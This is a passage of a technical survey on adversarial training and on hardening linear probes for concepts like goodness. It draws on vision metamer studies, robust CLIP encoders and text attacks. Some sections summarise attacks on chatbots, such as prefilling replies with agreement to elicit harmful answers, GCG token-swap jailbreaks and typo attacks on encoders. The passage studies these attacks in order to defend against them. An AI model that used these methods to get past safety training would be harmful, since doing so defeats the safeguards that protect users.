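$$A = 0.9\,g + 0.1\,t \qquad\qquad B = 0.1\,g + 0.9\,t$$

Probes A and B both give their highest score, 1, to a text that is entirely good and entirely pleasant, and their lowest, 0, to one that is neither. Maximising either probe's score therefore produces a warm account of a good deed. But a text that is entirely good and not at all pleasant ($g=1$, $t=0$) scores 0.9 on probe A and 0.1 on probe B.

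*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves a much more general version. Suppose we know where a function has its maximum and minimum, and its values there, and want to predict its value at other inputs. For any prediction rule, there is a function with the same two extremes for which the rule is off by at least half the function's range at some input. Always guessing the midpoint of the range does no worse. The result covers neural networks and even convex functions, and linear functions of several variables cannot be predicted reliably either.

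Geirhos and colleagues allow a partial exception for functions that change slowly. If a score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, every input within distance $r$ of the highest-scoring input scores at most $Lr$ below it. Adversarial training tends to flatten a classifier around its training data, so a hardened classifier's highest-scoring input may reveal more about the scores of nearby inputs, though still little about those of distant ones.

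Comparing activations can also show whether a network processes an optimised image the way it processes real ones. Geirhos and colleagues did this with Inception-V1, an image classifier with ordinary training. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for an optimised "cat" image differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for pictures of pizza did. They became more similar only in the last third. A hardened network might show more similarity in the earlier layers. The check needs only activations, so it would work on optimised text too.

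### A readable picture of the wrong thing

A hardened classifier can also produce a clear image of something outside the class. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) split an adversarially trained ResNet-50's score for each ImageNet class into components, each reflecting one way the training photographs of that class differ from one another. They then started from a plain grey image and altered it to raise one component at a time. For "hummingbird", raising one component produced a bird feeder with no bird.

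About 15% of the hummingbird training photographs show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. To test whether feeders affected classification, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird", including photographs that showed bees, which have their own class. One person went through ten components for each of the 1,000 classes and marked 337 as misleading. After a second person checked these, 322 remained, across 233 classes.

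Neuhaus and colleagues optimised single components, which makes a stray feature easier to isolate. Stray features also appear when images are optimised for a whole class. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), changing a picture toward "white shark" often added the bars of a diving cage, because many of the training photographs contain one. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports human faces and hands in images changed toward "tench", a fish that anglers like to be photographed holding. The paper also reports similar features in classifiers without adversarial training.

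None of these features is the kind of faint pattern that hardening removes. A feeder is still visible after any small change to the pixels, so it is a robust feature, and using it helps the classifier predict the training labels. Applause might be a similar feature for a moral probe. A search could produce a fluent paragraph about a cheering crowd, and a reader who noticed a good deed in it might conclude that the probe detects goodness rather than applause.

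### The rest of the classifier's set

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much else a classifier puts in the same class as its recognisable examples. They define its perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as all images to which it gives that class with high confidence:

$$\text{PM} = \{\,x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

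Here $D$ is the number of colour values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To draw a sample, they filled an image with uniform random noise and followed the gradient to raise the log-probability of the class, clipping values to the permitted range. They stopped once confidence passed 0.9. They repeated this up to a million times and measured how the samples spread out.

Their main measure is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction, then

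$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This measure equals 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction. The other measure uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a $d$-dimensional surface, the ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $m$ with probability $m^{-d}$. The second neighbour is at least 10% further away than the first in 39% of cases in 10 dimensions, but almost never in 500. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is extremely large, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

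For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 and the neighbour estimate at least 500. Photographs of a single class gave about 10 and 20. Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as accuracy under attack rose, but even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250. Salvatore and colleagues also looked at individual samples:

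| Accuracy under attack at 8/255 | Participation ratio | Classes with recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average | none |
| 43.2% | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none |
| 60.0% | dog 307, horse 289 | dog, horse |
| 71.1% | horse 140, dog 133, deer 80 | horse, dog, deer |

Recognisable samples appeared only in the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. On ImageNet, the classes of a standard ResNet-50 had more than 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. Samples from the most robust ImageNet networks showed textures and parts of objects.

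Confidence varies continuously with the pixels, so an image at 95% stays above 90% after any small enough change. The full set of images above 90% therefore always has 3,072 dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues instead measured the spread of the images their search reached. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072, so their figure of 3,060 means that the samples were about as varied as the noise they came from. Almost any noise image has another close to it that the network confidently labels "cat", which still counts strongly against the view that the network has the human concept of a cat.

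The threshold also excludes many ordinary pictures. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test photographs they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold selects images that the network rates as more typical of "dog" than most photographs of dogs. Likewise, a moral probe might give its highest scores to texts unlike any account of a good deed that a person would write.

### The gibberish control

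A large set might reflect a broad concept. To check this, Salvatore and colleagues used CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and captions in a shared space, where cosine similarity measures how well they match. They searched for images that scored at least 0.6 with a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". Ordinary photographs score around 0.3 with simple captions like this, and white noise scores around 0.25. The images they found looked like noise and had a participation ratio above 135,000.

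They then repeated the search with a string of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The samples again looked like noise, and the dimension was statistically indistinguishable from that of the real captions. So neither the high score nor the size of the set depended on the caption expressing a concept. The equivalent test for a moral probe would be to optimise against a direction fitted to arbitrary labels and see whether the scores rise just as easily.

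It would be wrong to conclude from the noise that CLIP has no idea what a bedroom looks like. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP networks, including one of the same design, with no hardening at all. They changed only the search. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, they built the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture up to the full 224 × 224:

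$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The search adjusts all the layers $P_r$ at once. Random shifts and added noise disrupt patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. After 100 steps, the search produced plausible images of volcanoes from a caption about a volcanic eruption in Iceland, whereas optimising the pixels directly for the same caption produced noise.

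Fort and Whitaker explain this by noting that both natural pictures and noise can match a caption, and the search determines which of them turn up. Readable results can therefore come from hardening the classifier or from improving the search. Similarly, when searching for text, a penalty on improbable words can make the results fluent whatever the probe tracks. Fort and Whitaker also had to steer the search away from images containing text, because spelling out the caption in an image could raise CLIP's score. A moral probe may have the same weakness and score a text highly because it states that somebody did the right thing.

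### Model metamers

Optimising a score explores only extreme inputs. Another approach starts from an ordinary input and looks for others that the network cannot tell apart from it. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) carried the idea over to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations $A$ for a photograph at one layer, started from white noise, and changed the noise over 24,000 steps to minimise

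$$\frac{\lVert A - A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

where $A'$ stands for the activations of the changing image. They kept a result only if its activations matched far better than those of random pairs of images and the network gave it the same class as the photograph. If the network ignores the same differences as people do, people should recognise the result.

Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers well, but their accuracy on metamers from the last layers of standard networks was close to chance (about 6%). The same happened with networks that learn without labels, and with speech networks, where listeners chose one word from 793.

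Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable in every vision network Feather and colleagues tested, though those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect, and a smoothness penalty during the search did not help as much as adversarial training. In the speech networks, attacking an internal stage that imitates the ear's frequency analysis worked better than attacking the sound wave itself. This is encouraging for hardening methods that act on a language model's internal vectors.

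However, greater robustness did not reliably come with more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, were equally robust, yet one had much more recognisable metamers than the other. These results fit poorly with the steady trend that Salvatore and colleagues found, but the methods differed. Salvatore and colleagues measured the spread of samples and judged recognisability by eye, while Feather and colleagues ran controlled experiments with people.

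A probe reads only the activations at its layer, so metamers, which have the same activations there, get the same score from every probe on that layer. If a string of nonsense is a metamer of "I gave the wallet back", any moral probe on that layer rates the two as equally good.

#### Other networks as judges

Feather and colleagues also tested whether other networks recognised each network's metamers. Other networks generally failed to recognise those from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, but recognised those from adversarially trained networks more often. Across 219 layers of the vision networks, recognition by other networks correlated closely with recognition by people. Feather and colleagues conclude that standard networks are insensitive to differences between images in ways peculiar to each network, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. *Understanding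 Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds on this result and attributes the peculiarities to both training data and network design.

Other networks could therefore screen optimised inputs before people see them, but a network cannot catch a mistake that it also makes. All four of Neuhaus and colleagues' classifiers mistook feeders for hummingbirds, and language models trained on similar text may well all confuse goodness with approval.

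#### How the search affects the verdict

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues argue in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) that results of this kind depend heavily on how one searches. They too started from random pixels and searched for an image that matched a photograph's activations, but they compared a plain search with one that favoured smooth, natural-looking images and one that favoured images as unlike the photograph as possible. They then used LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity tuned on human judgements, to check how often the result looked more like the photograph than like the starting noise.

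| CIFAR-10 network | Plain search | Natural-looking images favoured | Dissimilar images favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | 0.3% | 41% | 1% |
| DenseNet-121, adversarially trained | 83% | 86% | 1% |

The hardened ResNet-18 appears quite human-like in one column and not at all human-like in another. People rated the plain search's results higher than LPIPS did, at 96% for the ResNet-18 and 39% for VGG16, but the gap between the two networks remained. VGG16 was nearly as robust as the other two networks, so adversarial training does not guarantee a human-like result in every network design.

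The last column may be too harsh, because its search optimised against LPIPS, the same measure used to score the results, and people did not rate these images. Still, the examples Nanda and colleagues show look nothing like the original photographs, which is enough to establish that a hardened network treats some very different images as the same. Nanda and colleagues recommend the plain search for comparing networks, and regard passing it as necessary but not sufficient for alignment with human perception. Feather and colleagues are equally cautious about their own test, since a network that simply copied its input would pass it perfectly.

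More recently, *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applied the method to networks that process graphs, and *MAME* used people's responses to guide the search.

### The starting point

Feather and colleagues chose white noise as a start so as not to favour any class of object. The choice matters because a short search leaves most of its start in place. In a simple model, Salvatore and colleagues treat the classifier's set as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with typical radius $R$. The expected squared distance to it from a random image is then about

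$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2$$

With $D = 3{,}072$ and realistic radii, this squared distance falls from about 500 when $d$ is small to about 50 when $d = D$. The squared distance between two random images is 512. In real networks, the search covered squared distances ranging from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets to nearly zero for the highest.

A standard network's "truck" is therefore almost exactly the noise that the search began with. If the search begins with a photograph of a dog, the result still looks like a dog. When Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs, the distances to the "truck" set were slightly shorter than from noise. With a hardened network, the search has to move further from its starting image, so more of what people see in the result comes from the classifier.

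The starting image also helps explain why Santurkar and colleagues made convincing images of animals with a robust classifier, while Salvatore and colleagues mostly got noise, even from fairly robust ones. Santurkar and colleagues started from the typical colours and rough layout of the target class. They also optimised for a fixed number of steps, whereas Salvatore and colleagues stopped at the edge of the set, where images are still close to the starting noise.

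Nanda and colleagues repeated some of their experiments from other starting points, and their scores hardly changed. This is reassuring as long as the starting point is unrelated to the target class. If it already belongs to that class, the result will be recognisable even if the search changes nothing.

Starting a text search from a real sentence helps keep the result fluent, but it also makes it easy to credit the probe with content that was already there. Suppose the search begins with "I found a wallet and gave it back" and ends with a longer and warmer version. Readers will call the result good, but they would have said the same of the original, and the search added only the warmth. Starting from a neutral sentence, or from an account of a theft, lets readers see what the search adds. Many unrelated starting sentences are needed to sample much of the range of texts the probe scores as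 good. Outcomes that recur across these searches, such as rescues or applause, are better evidence of what the probe tracks than any single story.

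## What changes when the thing being hardened is a linear probe on a frozen network?

In the vision studies, adversarial training changed every layer of an image classifier, whereas hardening a moral probe changes only a single layer on top of a frozen network. Hardening the probe is much easier, because a short formula replaces the search for attacks. But the frozen network determines most of the input gradient that an optimiser follows, so the vision result may not carry over.

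### The worst case in closed form

Let $y$ be $+1$ for a sentence with the label "good" and $-1$ for one with the label "bad". The probe classifies the sentence correctly when its margin, $m = y(w\cdot h+b)$, is above zero. Suppose an attacker can add any vector $\delta$ to the activations $h$, provided its length is at most $\varepsilon$. The margin changes by $y\,w\cdot\delta$, which is lowest when $\delta$ points exactly opposite to $yw$ and uses the whole allowance. Hence

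$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\; y\big(w\cdot(h+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; m-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is the length of $w$. An L∞ limit instead caps the change to each activation at $\varepsilon$, like the limits per colour value for images. The worst case is then $m-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose $w=(3,4)$, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a good sentence has a margin of 0.8. The length of $w$ is 5, so the worst L2 change is $(-0.12,\,-0.16)$. It lowers the margin by $0.36+0.64=1$, to −0.2. The worst L∞ change is $(-0.2,\,-0.2)$, which lowers the margin by $0.6+0.8=1.4$, to −0.6. Either attack makes the probe classify the sentence as bad. With 2,048 activations, the same $\varepsilon$ allows a change about 45 times as long under L∞ as under L2.

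How well this sentence withstands an L2 attack depends on its distance from the boundary between good and bad, $m/\lVert w\rVert_2$, which is 0.16 here. Smaller weights alone would not increase that distance. Dividing $w$ and $b$ by ten cuts the margin to 0.08 and the length of $w$ to 0.5, and the worst L2 case is still negative, at −0.02. To increase the distance, training has to turn $w$ or move the boundary.

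Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove a general version of the formula for convex losses and any norm. For a probe with the usual logistic loss, adversarial training against activation changes therefore comes down to minimising

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log\!\Big(1+e^{-(m_i-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert)}\Big)$$

with $\lVert w\rVert_2$ or $\lVert w\rVert_1$ depending on the attack.

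### Comparison with ridge penalties

Hardening resembles ordinary regularisation, but its effect on the weights depends on how well the probe is doing. A ridge penalty, a common way to keep a probe's weights small, adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ to the loss, while hardening puts the norm inside the loss. Differentiating the formula shows that the pull on $\lVert w\rVert$ from hardening equals $\varepsilon$ times the average probability that the probe gives the wrong label under attack. This pull fades as the probe becomes confident, whereas a ridge penalty keeps pulling.

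Ribeiro and colleagues analyse adversarial training for linear regression, where the model predicts a number. With more weights than examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Adversarial training picks the exact fit with the smallest norm for every attack size up to a threshold that depends on the data, whereas ridge regression only approaches that solution as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. A large enough attack drives all the weights to zero. At attack sizes between these extremes, on data from 442 diabetes patients, L2 hardening gave weights similar to ridge regression's, and L∞ hardening gave weights almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso, a method that penalises $\lVert w\rVert_1$ and sets many weights to exactly zero.

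Classification is closer to what a moral probe does. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) studies linear classifiers without the constant $b$, using the loss $e^{-m}$, which resembles the logistic loss when predictions are confident. Li and colleagues assume that some $w$ classifies every training example correctly, which is normal for a probe with far more weights than training sentences. Ordinary training then slowly turns $w$ toward the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. They prove that L2 hardening converges to the same direction, as long as $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the distance from the maximum-margin boundary to the nearest example.

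The attack does speed up convergence. With a well-chosen $\varepsilon$, the remaining error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ training steps, compared with $1/\log T$ for ordinary training. A hardened probe and an ordinary one could therefore point in different directions merely because the ordinary probe needed more steps.

Li and colleagues show that if $\varepsilon$ is larger than that distance, hardening is equivalent to ordinary training with an explicit penalty on the norm. In the L2 case, some ridge penalty would give the same weights. Under this loss, ridge probes can therefore reach any direction that L2 hardening leads to, if one counts the limit of a vanishing penalty. Hardening can still turn the direction considerably when the classes overlap, as in Ilyas and colleagues' example with two clouds of points, but a ridge penalty can too.

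With other norms, the direction can change even when the classes don't overlap. Suppose all the good sentences have activations $(2,1)$ and all the bad ones have $(-2,-1)$. L2 hardening keeps $w$ proportional to $(2,1)$. Solving Li and colleagues' equations for an L∞ attack gives a direction proportional to $(2-\varepsilon,\ 1-\varepsilon)$ up to $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the first activation has three times the weight of the second, and from $\varepsilon=1$ the second has no weight. If the two activations represented different properties, the choice of norm would help determine which property the probe responds to.

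A well-tuned ridge probe is therefore the obvious control for a hardened one. Gao and colleagues tested the effect of the ridge penalty $\lambda$ using language models and six labelled datasets. They repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the training data, refitted each probe and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. Averaged over layers, the typical similarity was 0.90 when they tuned the penalty and 0.81 when they fixed it in advance. Tuning also raised accuracy at the best layer by about three percentage points. If hardening a moral probe brought a similar gain in stability, we would need to try a better ridge penalty before attributing the gain to adversarial training.

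### The network's part in the input gradient

The gradient of the score with respect to the activations is simply $w$, the same for every sentence. A search for text needs the gradient with respect to the input $x$, which for a language model means the vectors that represent the tokens. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x\,\text{score} \;=\; J(x)^{\top}w \;=\; \sum_k w_k\,\nabla_x h_k(x)$$

where $J(x)$ is the network's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each activation responds to each number in the input. The input gradient is thus a weighted sum of the individual activations' gradients. Hardening the probe changes the weights in this sum, but the frozen network fixes everything that goes into it.

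In principle, reweighting the activations can remove noise from a probe's input gradient. For example, suppose an input has two numbers, the first meaningful and the second noise, and two activations have gradients $(1,9)$ and $(1,8)$. A probe with $w=(0.5,\,0.5)$ has the input gradient $(1,\,8.5)$, which is mostly noise. With $w=(-8,\,9)$, the noise cancels and the gradient is $(1,\,0)$. But the second $w$ is about 17 times as long as the first, and the margin formula penalizes length. Hardening against activation changes therefore discourages the large opposing weights that would remove the noise.

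One can also harden the probe against changes to the input while the network stays frozen. For small changes of length up to $\varepsilon$, the worst-case margin is about $m-\varepsilon\lVert J(x)^\top w\rVert_2$, so training does favour weights that cancel noise. But $J(x)$ varies from sentence to sentence while $w$ stays the same, so a cancellation that works for a sentence about a lost wallet may fail for one about a broken promise.

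Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, separate the two contributions. For a probe with a single score, their argument gives

$$|\text{score}(x+\delta)-\text{score}(x)| \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert_2\;\lVert h(x+\delta)-h(x)\rVert_2$$

Probe training controls the first factor and the network fixes the second. In one of their image experiments, penalising large weights cut the norm of the linear layer from 4.4 to 2.1, while the network's own sensitivity stayed at 0.98. The increase in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46, but part of that improvement may be superficial, because smaller weights also shrink the margins and make the loss less sensitive without moving the boundary.

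The inequality is also only an upper limit, so it guarantees a stable score when the activations are stable but does not prove that every probe on a fragile network is fragile. For a simplified two-layer model, *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) shows that ordinary pretraining can leave a later classifier vulnerable, while adversarial pretraining can pass robustness on to it. Experiments are needed to determine how much robustness a probe can recover in a real network.

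### Linear heads on ordinary and robust networks

Image researchers have run those experiments on linear heads, which are probes with one score per class. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) froze two ResNet-50s, one with ordinary ImageNet training and one with adversarial training. They then fitted a linear head to each, using CIFAR-10 photographs and no attacks. The head on the ordinary network classified 90.5% of normal photographs correctly, but only 0.01% under attack. The head on the robust network classified 88.3% and 22.7% correctly, so it was partly robust even though it had not been trained against attacks itself.

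Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) ran the more relevant test in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, where they adversarially trained the head and updated nothing else. They attacked the input images in both training and testing, changing each colour value by up to 8/255. Caltech256 is a collection of photographs of 256 kinds of object.

| Frozen vision transformer | CIFAR-10, normal | CIFAR-10, attacked | Caltech256, normal | Caltech256, attacked |
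|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on ImageNet | 53.0% | 0.2% | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| CLIP, ordinary training on a larger dataset | 74.9% | 0.0% | 26.1% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet | 84.4% | 35.8% | 79.4% | 48.2% |

On the ordinary networks, hardening the head achieved almost nothing. Robustness was possible on these tasks, since accuracy under attack reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and 26% on Caltech256 when Hua and colleagues adversarially trained all the weights, starting from the same ordinary ImageNet network. A larger pretraining dataset did not help either, as the CLIP row shows. Even on a robust network, most of the protection comes from the frozen layers. With a Swin Transformer on Caltech256, adversarial training of the head supplied only 13% of the final robustness, and the head would have had the rest without it.

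Still, the head's weights affect robustness once the network has robust features. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, took adversarially trained networks, froze everything below the head and retrained the head on normal images. With a ResNet-18 hardened on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to distance 3, retraining raised normal accuracy from 59.3% to 67.7% but lowered accuracy under attack from 22.9% to 8.7%. The new head evidently relied on fragile features that remained in the robust network but that the old head had made little use of. With a network hardened only up to distance 0.5, retraining lowered robustness by about one point. This may be why Shafahi and colleagues saw no loss when they retrained only the last layer of their robust networks.

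The gradients follow the same pattern. In Shafahi and colleagues' pictures, the input gradients of a CIFAR-100 head on the robust ImageNet network resembled the target class, although the network had not been hardened on CIFAR-100. The gradients of a head on the ordinary network did not. Hua and colleagues found much the same with adversarially trained heads. On an ordinary network, the gradients had a clear structure only if training had changed the whole network, not just the head. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) shows that researchers can visualise even single features of a robust network without the extra constraints usually needed to keep such images from turning into noise. A linear probe's gradient is a weighted sum of the features' gradients, so it is much more likely to be readable when theirs are.

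Using a non-linear probe does not easily solve this problem. Shafahi and colleagues added up to five layers between an ordinary network and its CIFAR-100 head, and accuracy under a standard attack seemed to rise from zero to 6.6%. A second attack with a different loss brought it back to zero. They suspect that the deeper head had only made the gradients too small for the first attack to follow. A probe can therefore appear hardened because the attack used to test it failed.

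Hardening a head on a robust network can take little compute. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found no significant difference between hardening linear heads with one-step attacks and with slower, many-step ones. None of these heads was attached to a language model, so the figures may differ for text, but the Jacobian argument also applies there.

### Three places to harden

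If hardening only the probe changes so little, the alternative is to train the network too. The options differ in what they leave unchanged.

| What one hardens | Where the attack acts | Weights that training changes | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe | Activations or input | $w$ and $b$ | Unchanged |
| The hidden layers | Activations of an inner layer | The network's weights | Changes |
| The whole encoder | Input | The encoder's weights | Changes |

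The middle option is latent adversarial training. Let $f$ stand for the layers up to the point of attack and $g$ for the layers after it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, minimise

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\theta$ covers the weights of both $f$ and $g$. If $f$ were a frozen network and $g$ a linear probe, this would reduce to the margin formula.

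Attacks can change activations by tiny amounts, which is impossible with words. They can also reach internal states that no real input would produce. Casper and colleagues consider this an advantage because it may cover failures that nobody has found an input for, though they keep each attacked activation within the range that normal inputs produce. The drawback for a moral probe is that people cannot judge whether an altered list of 2,048 numbers still deserves its label, whereas they can judge an altered sentence.

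One of Casper and colleagues' experiments is close to the moral case. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to detect text in which someone gets injured, attacked the third of its 24 layers, and tested it on deceptive examples that people had written. Latent attacks improved the trade-off between normal and robust performance by only about 1% more than attacks on the word vectors did. On images, the advantage of latent attacks over attacks on pixels was 68%.

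Attacks with a specific goal have brought larger benefits in chatbots. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked four layers at once, pushing the model toward a harmful answer while training it to refuse. One test began the model's reply with words of agreement and let the model continue. On this test, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 49% of the time before training, 14% after training on refusals alone, and 7% after they added attacks on the word vectors and hidden layers. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

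A small loss like that may be acceptable in a product, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what the original network represented. If text optimised on the hardened network is recognisably good, the concept may have been in the original network, or the training may have created it. Similar outputs from the two networks do not show which is true, because training could rotate all the activations in one layer and adjust the next layer to compensate. The outputs would stay the same, but the old probe's $w$ would now point in an arbitrary direction.

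### Keeping the new embeddings near the old ones

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to limit this damage while hardening an entire encoder. They wanted a robust version of CLIP's image encoder that could replace the original in larger systems without retraining them. An earlier method, TeCoA, adversarially trained the encoder to match ImageNet photographs with their class names. This can distort the embeddings (the encoder's output vectors) of everything outside those classes. TeCoA's loss also ignores embedding length, which some systems use.

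Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, uses no labels. For each image $x$ it minimises

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the frozen original encoder and $\phi$ is the copy in training. The attacker looks for the altered image $z$ whose new embedding lies furthest from the old embedding of the unaltered image, and training pulls it back. Since $z$ may equal $x$, a small loss also means that the unaltered image has nearly the same embedding as before. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that an image's similarity to any caption then stays nearly the same too.

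The same reasoning works for a linear probe, which becomes robust here without any change to its weights. An old probe's score for any attacked image on the new encoder is within $\lVert w\rVert_2\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$ of its score for the unaltered image on the old encoder. With $w=(3,4)$ and a FARE loss of 0.01, the score can move by at most $5\times0.1=0.5$, so a margin of 0.8 stays at 0.3 or above.

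The method takes about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training, but the new encoder is not a perfect copy. Schlarmann and colleagues tested it in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on four captioning and question-answering tasks. With the original encoder, LLaVA's average score was 76.2 on normal images and 1.0 under attack at 4/255. With encoders trained at 4/255, the scores were 65.0 and 26.3 for FARE, and 55.2 and 24.0 for TeCoA. FARE trained at half that strength scored 71.1 on normal images.

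Unlike hardening a probe, hardening the encoder also restores readable results. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses robust CLIP encoders to reconstruct images from their embeddings and generate images from arbitrary text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs hardening too.

FARE's main advantage for a moral probe is that the adversary never uses moral labels, so the training doesn't directly teach the encoder what is good. The new encoder keeps the old one's confusions along with its knowledge. If the old encoder placed cheerful accounts of fraud close to good deeds, the new one probably will too. However, the guarantee covers only inputs where the FARE loss is small, which in practice means inputs similar to the training data. A search for the highest score soon reaches inputs unlike the training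 data, where nothing keeps the two encoders' outputs close.

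## Does adversarial training make optimised text readable?

The vision studies got recognisable pictures from networks that process pixels, but moral probes mostly score text. If hardening worked the same way on text, searching for the highest-scoring input would produce readable text. In the closest test so far, optimising text against a hardened encoder recovered more of the right words than optimising against an ordinary one, but it produced few proper sentences. When optimised text does read well, it is usually because researchers built a language model into the search.

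### Discrete words and reversed meanings

A search can brighten a pixel by 1%, but no word lies 1% of the way from "kept" to "returned". Language models turn tokens into vectors, which an attacker can move by any amount, but the new vector usually belongs to no word. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (Barham and Feizi, 2019) therefore restricted the attacker to moving each word's vector toward one of its nearest neighbours, and kept only the largest moves in each film review. The original reviews had an average perplexity of 117.9 per word, compared with 122.5 after unrestricted attacks and 119.0 after restricted ones. The restriction on the attack made the attacked text more natural, so the improvement is weak evidence about the classifier.

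Searches for a whole input usually avoid in-between vectors by swapping tokens, as Thompson and colleagues did. Their method extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a common attack on chatbots, which uses the gradient to rank possible replacements. But a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the ranking on Gemma 2 2B, an open language model. Among the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, helpful swaps were almost as common near the bottom as near the top, although the biggest improvements clustered at the top. Runs from the same starting text also ended at quite different scores. A search on text can therefore produce gibberish, or fail, even when the gradient points in a sensible direction.

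The other obstacle is that changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning, which makes the label wrong if adversarial training keeps it fixed. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) is a word-level attack designed to keep its changes natural. A masked language model, which predicts the words that fit each position in a sentence, proposes replacements. The attack then searches for a combination of them that changes the classifier's output, with a penalty for unnatural wording. When allowed to replace up to 25% of the words, it changed an ordinary sentiment classifier's output in 93.5% of cases.

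Words that fit the same position in a sentence often mean opposite things. In "I returned the wallet", "kept" fits as well as "returned". According to *Robustness in Both Domains*, Hou and colleagues reported that 56.5% of their attacks changed the sentence's meaning. Some of the classifier's new answers may therefore have been correct, which makes such attacks risky to use for training a moral probe.

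### Hardening a text encoder against typos

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) avoids word-level attacks for this reason and uses typos instead. Its method, LEAF, hardens CLIP's text encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues had already hardened the image encoder with FARE, and LEAF uses the FARE loss with altered captions in place of altered images. The attacker may insert, delete or replace one character in a caption, as long as no new English word appears, so "stop sign" may become "stop gign" but "cat" may not become "car".

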